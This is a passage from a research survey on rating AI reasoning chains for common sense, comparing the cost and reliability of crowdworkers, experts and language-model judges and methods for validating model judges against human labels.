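|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge workers | 10 | 4,000 | $2,400 | 508 |
| Outside students | 5 | 2,000 | $1,000 | 265 |
| Developers | 3 | 1,200 | $600 | 202 |

The researchers couldn't get even one rating per conversation from the developers, who had scored 177 of the 400 after several months. In theory, three developers could replace ten Surge workers at a quarter of the cost. At the Surge workers' usual speed of 2.8 minutes per conversation, the developers' 202 ratings would have taken less than ten hours. The hourly cost was trivial, but there were only three developers, and they evidently had other things to do. The outside students were also hard to recruit, and repeated invitations met with little interest, perhaps because people enjoy chatting with a program more than reading somebody else's chat.

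The $240 is also a little low. In the ABC-Eval study, Finch and colleagues aimed to pay Surge workers $20 an hour and set the rates from a pilot. At the workers' actual speed, $0.60 comes to about $12.80 an hour. Paying the intended wage would have cost $374.

More detailed judgements cost far more. Labelling every reply in the 400 conversations with all 16 ABC-Eval labels cost $3,423. A researcher interested only in common sense could buy just the label for contradicting common knowledge, which cost $0.92 per conversation, or $368 for the whole set. But that label doesn't cover missing steps, so a full check of reasoning chains would need at least one more.

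Recruitment was a problem for that study too. Finch and colleagues had planned to use three groups: students, Surge workers and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In a trial, each group had two weeks to label five conversations, and only the Surge workers finished. Few students took part, and few of the Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. The Surge workers, however, earned twice as much per hour, and a company employee had picked the pool of 125 for their good work on earlier projects. Calling them ordinary members of the public would therefore be misleading, although they had no special knowledge of chatbots.

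It isn't clear how much the screening itself improved the ratings. In a pilot with four undergraduates, alpha was 0.43 for everyone and 0.45 for those who passed the training, but the pilot was too small to show whether the difference was real. The students tended to improve from one training round to the next, and they said the training helped them understand the task but added to their workload.

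*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off across the field. Trained experts usually agree with each other more and detect smaller differences than crowdworkers, but they are harder to recruit, and hiring professionals doesn't scale. Researchers therefore often settle for crowdworkers.

### When several non-experts can replace an expert

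Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) made the best-known defence of non-experts in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They had Mechanical Turk workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, with ten workers per item. In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each expressed emotions such as anger and joy.

Across six emotions, one expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, while one worker's had an average correlation of 0.42. The average of four workers' ratings did as well as one expert's, but the number of workers needed varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers didn't quite match one expert.

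Another task is closer to judging a step in a reasoning chain. Workers read two sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". A majority vote of ten workers matched the official answers 89.7% of the time, close to the 91% to 96% rate at which experts had agreed with each other on such questions.

In a third task, the workers chose which kind of president a text referred to. Their votes matched the official answer for all but one of 177 examples, and in that one they corrected the experts. The sentence was about the Egyptian president planning a visit to Libya, but the official label was "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it. Snow and colleagues paid about $26 for all 21,690 labels in the study.

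These results fit the Spearman-Brown formula. The tasks suited averaging because the items were short and required only common knowledge, such as what a president is. Reasoning chains about umbrellas also require only common knowledge, but they take longer to read, and a worker can easily skip a step.

### When more raters don't help

Raters of longer texts seem to share mistakes that averaging can't correct. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had workers rate paragraph-length stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. Half of the stories were by people and half by GPT-2, by then an old model. Workers who saw one story at a time gave both kinds similar scores, but English teachers rated the human stories higher.

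In every experiment, three workers rated each of 200 stories, so each average rested on 600 ratings and a shortage of raters wasn't the problem. The workers seem to have lacked a sense of what a good story would look like on the scale. When they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side, they rated the human one significantly higher. The comparison gave them some of the discernment that the teachers already had. For reasoning chains, researchers could similarly show raters a sound chain next to the one under test, though the raters might then penalise a good chain for taking a different route.

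Many workers also read too quickly. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story of up to 150 words and its four scores. Mechanical Turk's timer overstated the time they spent because it kept running while workers had several stories open. It recorded an average of 360 seconds for one worker whose actual average was 22. At $0.20 a story, a worker at that pace earns about $33 an hour, much more than one who reads carefully.

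The usual safeguards against poor ratings did little to help. Researchers often admit only workers with a high approval rate, but Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of at least 98%, because clients seldom reject bad work. Even with every safeguard, the results changed from day to day. The same human-written stories scored 3.71 for relevance on two days and 3.46 on another, with different workers each time. A researcher who tested one chatbot on Monday and another on Wednesday could mistake a change of workers for a difference between the chatbots.

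The teachers were imperfect raters too. They took longer to rate GPT-2's stories than the human-written ones and agreed less about them, perhaps because incoherent stories are hard to interpret.

In translation, the choice of raters can change which system wins. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated entries from a 2020 translation contest, along with human translations. Professional translators marked every error in a text, and the penalty was usually five points for a major error and one for a minor error. Other professionals scored the same texts on a scale from 0 to 6, as did crowdworkers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the one based on marked errors, calculated from the published ranks.

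| Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| The contest's own raters | 0.43 | −0.05 |

Professionals produced almost the same ranking with either method, so for ranking systems their knowledge of translation mattered more than the detailed error scheme. Crowdworkers did well in one language pair and badly in the other. They also used much less of the scale. For English to German, their averages for the ten sources all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. (The professionals rated each sentence three times and the crowdworkers only once, which would make the crowd's rankings noisier but doesn't explain why they were so lenient.)

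Freitag and colleagues present their results mainly as a warning about crowdworkers, but the contest's own ratings show that qualified raters don't guarantee a good evaluation. The contest used crowdworkers for Chinese to English and a mixture of researchers and translators for English to German. The researchers and translators matched the professionals' ranking far less well than the crowdworkers did. They ranked a human translation that deliberately paraphrased the original last, while the crowdworkers ranked it fifth and the professionals third. This may be due more to the contest's design than to the raters, because it collected less than one usable rating per sentence and its raters didn't all see the same texts.

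The study also weakens the case for always preferring people to metrics. Almost all the automatic metrics in the contest matched the professionals' rankings of the translation programs better than the contest's human ratings did. But the metrics did poorly at ranking the best translations. The professionals had put every human translation above every program, and once the list included human translations, the metrics' average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the professionals fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English to German, and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English.

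Freitag and colleagues estimate that a ranking that correlates at 0.9 with their full results would need 951 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Comparing ten systems would therefore take about 9,500 ratings for the first language pair and 37,200 for the second.

### Amateurs and professionals judging an argument

Professionals do better with translation, as expected, because it requires knowledge of two languages. Rating financial analyses is more like rating reasoning chains, because the raters had to judge arguments. In *Beyond Turing Test*, Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2024) showed investment analyses written by either human analysts or GPT-4 to eight finance students and five professionals with more than five years in the industry. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

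| Raters | Convincing: GPT-4 | Convincing: analysts | Logical: GPT-4 | Logical: analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.13 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 3.30 |
| Professionals | 2.80 | 3.48 | 3.04 | 3.61 |

The students and the professionals ranked the sources in opposite orders. If the professionals were right, hiring more students would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking. Judging logic can require knowledge of the subject, because a reader who doesn't know how a business works may not notice that an argument has skipped a step.

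It isn't certain that the professionals were right. They may have recognised better reasoning, or simply preferred the kind of report they were used to. The participants also predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. Both groups were correct about 61% of the time after reading a neutral summary, but after reading an analysis, the students' accuracy fell to 46% and the professionals' to 45%. The professionals had no advantage on the one measure that didn't depend on opinion, though three-day price movements are hard for anyone to predict.

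The professionals didn't agree closely with one another about logic either. Their alpha was 0.39, compared with 0.14 for the students, and both groups agreed much more about grammar. The experiment cost about $1,280 for 75 cases, or $17 each, with at least two students and two professionals per case. The full set of 234 would have cost about $4,000, which Takayanagi and colleagues considered prohibitive.

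Some qualities may be too hard for crowdworkers to judge, even when the subject matter isn't specialised. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a study that recommends experts for judging whether a text is useful and free of repetition, and considers crowdworkers suitable for other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully. Usefulness is close to what raters have to judge in an explanation, which is whether it tells the listener what they need to know.

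### Crowdworkers who use AI

The workers in the 2008 and 2021 studies had no chatbot capable of doing the task for them. A worker today can paste a reasoning chain into a chatbot and submit its answer. Payment per item encourages this, as it encourages skimming, because workers earn more by finishing items faster.

Raters who submit a model's scores as their own would be hard to detect from the ratings, because they can make the ratings look more reliable even though fewer people have read the chains. Suppose that any two honest raters' scores have a correlation of 0.3, and that a model's scores have the same correlation with an honest rater's. If a third of the raters submit scores from the same model, one pair of raters in nine will agree perfectly, and the average correlation between raters will rise from 0.30 to about 0.38. If half of them do, it will rise to about 0.48.

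Test questions wouldn't reliably catch crowdworkers who have a model do their ratings, since a good model will pass most of them. Reading times might reveal a worker who answers in five seconds, but not one who leaves the page open for a minute. Supervised sessions with raters paid for their time would be safer, but they bring back the cost and recruitment problems that crowdsourcing was meant to avoid. A well-vetted pool of crowdworkers is a compromise, because its workers have a reputation and steady income to lose.

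The harm from replacing human raters with a model depends on the purpose of the ratings. A developer choosing between two chatbots may lose little if the model's ratings are good. But a researcher who wants to know whether ordinary people would accept a chain needs to ask people, and can't treat a model's prediction of their answers as evidence.

### Choosing raters for a reasoning chain

The right rater depends on what the researcher wants to know.

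| Question | Rater | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would the intended users accept the chain? | Several ordinary people from that group who didn't help to build it | Their acceptance is what makes the chain commonsense-correct |
| Is a specialised step true? | Someone with subject knowledge | Laypeople may all lack the same fact, so a larger panel won't help |
| Does the chain contain a contradiction or a missing step? | Someone who has trained on marked examples | Untrained readers miss many gaps and draw the line in different places |
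| Why did the program produce a bad chain? | A developer | Finding the cause takes knowledge of how the program searches |
| Did the explanation satisfy this user? | The user | The user knows best what they wanted to find out |

Some chains need more than one kind of rater. For the flower bulb command, a gardener could confirm that people plant the bulbs in autumn, and ordinary users could then say whether the explanation makes that clear to someone who didn't know.

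An ordinary panel would have been affordable for CLUE. Ten people judging one chain for each of the 132 commands would have produced 1,320 ratings. At a minute per rating and $20 an hour, the panel would have cost $440, not counting the time to recruit the raters and test them on chains with known faults.

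## Language models as judges of reasoning chains

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) paid about $12 to have a language model rate 13,500 reasoning chains. At that rate, rating one chain for each of CLUE's 132 commands would cost about 12 cents, compared with $440 for a panel of ten people. A model judge (a language model that scores another system's output) doesn't need a reference, so in principle it can test whether a chain is commonsense-correct, which premise 1 says no metric does.

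The premise was already doubtful in 2021, because a commonsense scorer for dialog came out the same year as CLUE. It is harder to tell whether that scorer, or any later one, works well enough to replace human judges.

### Earlier scorers

Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation*, had crowdworkers rate the commonsense plausibility of about 2,100 replies from 1 to 10, then trained a small neural network to predict the ratings. One input was the number of ConceptNet links between words in the reply and words earlier in the conversation. ConceptNet is a database of everyday facts, such as "doctors are found in hospitals". Another input was the probability that the chatbot DialoGPT assigned to the reply.

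The network's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.21 with the ratings, compared with 0.12 for a version without the probabilities and 0.06 for one without the links. Zhou and colleagues concede that this is far from a reliable scorer. Counting links is a crude test because a reply that linked umbrellas to rain would get credit for the link whether it said umbrellas keep rain off or attract it.

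*ACCENT* (Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues, 2023) checks what a reply implies about events. In one example, a chatbot's reply implies that someone who likes to paint needs an oxygen mask. A language model extracts this pair of events and the relation between them. COMET, the model that CLUE queries for everyday causes and effects, then generates ten things that a person who likes to paint might need, such as a paint brush. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the oxygen mask and the closest of the ten. ACCENT averages the scores of all the pairs in a reply.

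On 100 test replies, ACCENT's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings, compared with 0.01 for the 2021 method retrained on the same data. With only 100 replies, ACCENT's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. A single rater's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of the other raters, about twice ACCENT's correlation with human ratings. ACCENT would be poorly suited to evaluating CLUE, because COMET would be checking steps that another version of COMET had generated. ACCENT also scores only the pairs it finds in the text, so a missing step does not lower a chain's score.

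In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about 7 million true and false statements to estimate how plausible a statement is. They tested it on 27 commonsense mistakes that people had caught ChatGPT making, along with a corrected version of each. Vera flagged 20 of the mistakes and only 2 of the corrections. It gave a plausibility of 0.04 to the claim that a marble sinks in mercury because the marble is less dense, but rated the false claim that someone can draw a diagonal in a triangle as plausible.

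Vera checks only the first of the four conditions for a correct chain, that each step is plausible. It would probably rate "closed windows block the sun" as plausible even in a chain about keeping a house dry, where the statement is irrelevant. Its developers warn that they didn't train it for long inputs, and that rewording or negating a statement can cause errors.

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) scores whole chains with 18 separate measures. Some compare the steps with the problem statement, and others estimate the probability that two steps contradict each other. Despite its name, the "Commonsense" measure works by detecting steps of a reference chain that the system left out. The measure for missing steps also needs a reference, so both have the same weakness as any comparison with a gold explanation.

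Without references, ROSCOE's correlation with expert judgements reached 0.66 on one set of commonsense questions and 0.54 on another. Each figure is the highest among many combinations of measure and type of error, so a researcher who had to choose one measure in advance should expect a lower correlation. ROSCOE achieved a perfect correlation in a test on artificially damaged explanations of commonsense answers, but it did so by detecting duplicated steps, which doesn't require common sense. The scores also varied between datasets, so a cut-off that detected repetition in one would have flagged nearly every chain in another, including the undamaged ones.

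### How a model judge scores a chain

Researchers can use a general-purpose language model as a judge by describing the standard in words. They split the chain into steps and give the model the user's command, the chain and a rubric, or written scoring guide. In an everyday chain, a step might score 5 if an ordinary person would immediately accept it as plausible and as following from the earlier steps, 3 if it is doubtful and 1 if it makes no sense.

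Here are two chains for the umbrella command, with invented scores.

| Step | Chain A | Score | Chain B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reminder arrives before the user leaves the house. | 5 | The user hears the reminder at breakfast. | 4 |
| 2 | The user takes the umbrella. | 5 | The user will probably remember the umbrella. | 4 |
| 3 | The rain makes the umbrella wet. | 5 | The umbrella keeps off most of the rain. | 4 |
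| 4 | Because the umbrella is wet, the user stays dry. | 1 | So the user stays fairly dry. | 3 |
| Average | | 4.0 | | 3.75 |
| Minimum | | 1 | | 3 |

Ranking by average score puts chain A first, although its last step is nonsense, while ranking by minimum score puts chain B first. Padding can also inflate the average. Four more obvious steps, each scoring 5, would raise chain A's average to 4.5 but leave its minimum at 1.

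If a chain is scored by its lowest step score, one mistaken low score is enough to reject a good chain. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, with independent mistakes, will reject 19% of good four-step chains and 34% of good eight-step chains. Multiplying the probabilities that the steps are right also penalizes long chains, since twenty steps that are each 97% likely to be right give a product of only 54%. A researcher could run the judge several times and take the median score for each step, which would remove random mistakes but not those the judge makes every time.

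Scoring steps one at a time can also miss a gap, because an omitted step gets no score. The judge may detect that the next step doesn't follow, but it makes sense to have it score the whole chain as well, based on whether the chain fits the user's situation and includes everything the listener needs. The final score could be the lower of the whole-chain score and the worst step's score.

The researcher then compares the judge's scores with human labels on a sample. Labels for individual steps are worth the extra cost, because a judge can reject a bad chain for the wrong reason. If a judge rejected chain A because of step 2, its verdict would match the human label for the whole chain, but it would have identified the wrong step as faulty.

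### Judging steps and judging whole chains

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) tested whether judging each step gives better verdicts on whole chains. They collected 1,002 chains that language models wrote in answer to questions about sport, general knowledge and everyday estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Each step received five labels from annotators. To pass, a factual step had to match a passage from Wikipedia, and a step that drew a conclusion had to follow from the earlier ones. A chain counted as correct only if all its steps passed.

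Four language models then judged the chains in two ways, by giving one verdict on the whole chain or by judging each step separately. When they judged each step, a program rejected the chain if any step failed. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect chains, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Judge | One verdict | Verdicts on steps, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
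| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 61.9 | 76.4 |

All four models did better when they judged chains step by step, mainly because they identified more of the incorrect chains. The test favors a strict rule because 80% of its chains were incorrect. False rejections would matter more on a set of mostly good chains. The models also tended to judge that a step followed logically from the earlier ones, and they missed many steps that didn't.

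These models are old, but Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found the same advantage with much stronger ones. They studied judges of research agents, which are programs that search for information over many steps and write a report. They had a language model plant one fault, such as missing evidence in a report, in a copy of each record of an agent's work. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the damaged copy. These are the success rates, in per cent, of three of the judges when they used a rubric.

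| Judge | Reasoning: whole record | Reasoning: single steps | Report: whole | Report: short passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |

Among 14 judges that scored whole records or reports, the best success rates were 46% for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in tool use and 48% for faults in reports. Ties between the original and the damaged copy counted as failures, and a judge that marks two nearly identical records out of five will often give them the same mark, so a rate near 50% does not mean that the judge was guessing. Qwen3-32B's 0% probably means that it overlooked the faults and gave both versions the same score, rather than that it preferred the damaged copy every time.

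Judging the whole record worked better for some faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic. This supports using both kinds of judgement for chains of everyday reasoning. The low success rates may not carry over, because an agent's record is far longer than such a chain, and newer models may also do better.

Rubrics had mixed effects. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged reports passage by passage, a rubric raised its success rate from 23% to 57%. For single reasoning steps, a rubric made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's rate and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 34% to 21%. *Time to REFLECT* suggests scoring several qualities at once can overload a weaker judge. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have had a similar difficulty with their detailed criteria.

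### Four scores or one impression

Pathak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score whole chains from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Faithfulness, in their sense, means that the reasoning is consistent and takes no unjustified leaps, not that it describes the computation behind the answer. Coherence is how smoothly the steps connect, utility is whether each step helps to solve the problem, and factuality is whether the claims are accurate and grounded in the problem. With s₁ to s₄ as the four scores,

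reasoning score = (1/4) Σ (sᵢ − 1) / 4,

which runs from 0 to 1.

To validate the judge, ten people scored 50 chains each on the same four qualities. Across the 2,000 pairs of scores, the Spearman correlation between the judge and the people was 0.73, and the two scores differed by at most one point in 78% of the pairs. This correlation is medium by Reiter's standard and far higher than ACCENT's 0.30, though the two studies used different material.

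The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, since two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The study also can't show how close the judge came to human performance, because only one person scored each chain.

Both the judge and the people saw the correct answer to each problem, so they could mark down a chain with a wrong answer without following its reasoning. They couldn't do this for CLUE, where every chain ends with the goal the user stated. The 0.73 also covers all six question sets together, of which four were mathematical and only CommonsenseQA was about everyday knowledge.

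Results from mathematics may not carry over to common sense. Pathak and colleagues tested how well models' reasoning scores on five sets of questions predicted their ranking on the sixth. They counted only the chains that each model was most confident in. The correlation was 0.93 for a set of school mathematics problems but only 0.47 for CommonsenseQA, the lowest of the six. With nine models, 0.47 isn't statistically significant.

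The judge's scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility were also so similar that it may in effect have been giving one overall rating three times. Across 54 combinations of model and question set, the correlations between these three scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Factuality correlated less strongly with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four qualities.

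The correlations don't prove this, because they compare averages over many chains, which usually correlate more strongly than single scores do. The qualities also overlap, since a chain that contradicts itself is usually hard to follow. A better test would plant one kind of fault in good chains and check whether only the matching score falls. The study accidentally included something close to this, because one model produced some chains that solved the problem and then kept repeating themselves. The judge gave one of these chains 5 for factuality but 2 for both faithfulness and utility. Repetition should lower utility, but it isn't obviously a lapse in consistency.

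If three of the four scores measure the same thing, averaging them hides faults just as averaging steps does. A chain that scores 5 on the three related qualities and 1 on factuality gets a reasoning score of 0.75, which is high for a chain that rests on an invented fact.

Judges may also share scoring tendencies with related models. GPT-4o scored within one point of GPT-4o-mini 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from a different company. When Pathak and colleagues repeated one of their main analyses with a Claude model as the judge, a correlation of 0.49 fell to 0.37. The finding still held, but some of its original strength may have come from the choice of judge. Order can also matter when a judge compares two outputs, so *Time to REFLECT* shows the judge each pair in both orders.

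Premise 1 is therefore no longer true as Arabshahi and colleagues stated it, since anyone can now use a language model to test a chain for common sense. A weaker version still holds, because none of these studies compares a model judge with several human raters on everyday chains like CLUE's, so they don't show that a model could replace the raters.

### Validating a judge with the ratings it would replace

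Using human ratings to validate a model judge can seem circular. If the ratings are good enough to test the judge, the researcher could have used them instead, and agreement with poorer ratings is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

Cost is a good answer to the first half of this objection. A researcher may be able to pay trained raters to label 100 chains carefully, with several opinions on each, but not 10,000. The researcher can use the small sample to measure how often the judge is wrong, and then have the judge label the remaining chains.

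The judge doesn't even have to be very accurate. Suppose the sample shows that it accepts 90% of good chains and 30% of bad ones, and that it then accepts 66% of 10,000 new chains. If g is the share of new chains that are good,

0.9g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.66,

so g = 0.6. The judge's own figure was six points too high, and the sample made it possible to correct it.

The correction applies only to averages, so it would help a researcher compare two versions of CLUE but would not help CLUE decide whether to store a particular chain. For that decision, a judge that accepts 30% of bad chains is risky. The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new chains as on the sample, which may not hold if the new version of CLUE produces more confidently worded explanations. A small sample also leaves some uncertainty. If a judge agrees with the labels on 85 of 100 chains,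 its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

The performance of the *AutoMetrics* method stopped improving at about 80 pieces of human feedback, which gives some evidence of how small the sample can be. In this method, a language model proposes criteria for a task, and model judges score outputs on those criteria. The method then weights the scores, together with some existing metrics, to predict human feedback.

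Agreement stopped rising at a low level, however. The paper reports Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, tau ranged from 0.15 for suggested changes to computer code to 0.38 for product descriptions. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.38 means that the metric and the people ordered 69% of pairs the same way. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, tau for travel plans was −0.03, which is no better than chance. Eighty ratings may therefore be enough to measure how good a judge is, but not to make it good. The criteria also worked less well when a different model applied them, so a laboratory that upgrades its judge should validate it again.

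The second half of the objection is harder to answer because the labels may contain the same mistakes as the judge's scores. Untrained readers overlook missing steps, so a researcher who chose a judge for its agreement with them would tend to favor one that overlooks missing steps too.

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, shows whether a judge could replace a member of the human panel. At least three people label the same sample of reasoning chains. The researcher leaves out one of them and checks, for each chain, whether the judge's label or the omitted rater's label is closer to the labels of the remaining raters.

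Suppose that the judge is closer on 12 of 100 chains, rater A is closer on 10, and they tie on the other 78. The judge then does at least as well as rater A on 90% of the chains, and rater A does at least as well as the judge on 88%. Because the judge is much cheaper, the test allows it to be slightly worse, by a margin that the researcher sets in advance. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the judge beats a rater if a significance test shows that it is less than 10 points behind. Here it is 2 points ahead with a standard error of about 5, so it beats rater A. The researcher repeats this for each rater, correcting for the number of comparisons, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

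This test is a fairer standard than a fixed correlation because it accounts for how much people disagree on the task. Pathak and colleagues couldn't have used it, since each of their chains had only one human rater. But the test compares the judge with a panel of human raters, so if the raters all miss the same gaps, a judge that also misses them will pass easily.

Planted faults avoid much of this problem, because the researcher knows where each fault is. In *Time to REFLECT*, two annotators still checked that each damaged copy contained the intended fault and that the original didn't. They agreed well (kappa = 0.86), probably because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding an unknown one.

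A researcher could easily add contradictions and irrelevant steps to everyday reasoning chains. Creating a gap by deleting a step would be harder, because listeners might accept the chain without that step. The researcher would need people to confirm that the gap mattered.

Outcomes are another possible standard. In *AutoMetrics*, researchers fitted metrics to an airline assistant's results on 25 practice tasks, then used the metrics to improve the assistant. Its success rate on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they optimised for success directly. A gain of three tasks is modest evidence, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the assistant's answers. Outcomes are less useful for judging explanations, since a phone assistant could deliver the umbrella reminder on time and still explain it badly.

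### When the judge is right and the label is wrong

If human labels contain mistakes, ranking judges by their agreement with those labels can place a worse judge above a better one. Suppose that 10 of 100 human labels are wrong. A perfect judge agrees with the other 90. A second judge that repeats six of the raters' mistakes and gets everything else right agrees with 96, so it ranks higher despite its six errors.

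The labels that Jacovi and colleagues collected show how this can happen. A factual step passed only if Wikipedia passages found by a search program supported it. The researchers examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. For 13 of these, the passage was relevant but the reader needed further knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's top football league. The labels are right about whether the passage supports the step, but if someone used them to test whether a judge can recognise true statements, a judge that accepted those 21 true steps would be marked wrong.

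The same could happen with CLUE's chain about the office keys, which the experts accepted. A judge that rejected it for its missing step would be wrong by the experts' standard, though most people would probably agree with the judge.

Researchers can look for such cases by asking another person to settle each disagreement between the judge and the label. That person should see the reasons for both verdicts without knowing which came from the model. Jacovi and colleagues had their annotators write a reason for every label, which makes this check possible.

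Checking only the chains on which the judge and the raters disagree can miss wrong labels. In the example with 10 wrong labels, this check would find all 10 if the judge were perfect, but only four with the second judge, which makes the same mistakes as the raters on the other six. Someone also has to recheck a random sample of the chains on which the judge and the raters agree.

Some reasoning chains have no right label. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of theirs because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for at least one step. Excluding these chains makes the test labels more reliable, but a judge in everyday use would still have to score similar ones. If three in five people accept a step, a judge that estimates a 60% chance of acceptance is more useful than one that is certain either way.
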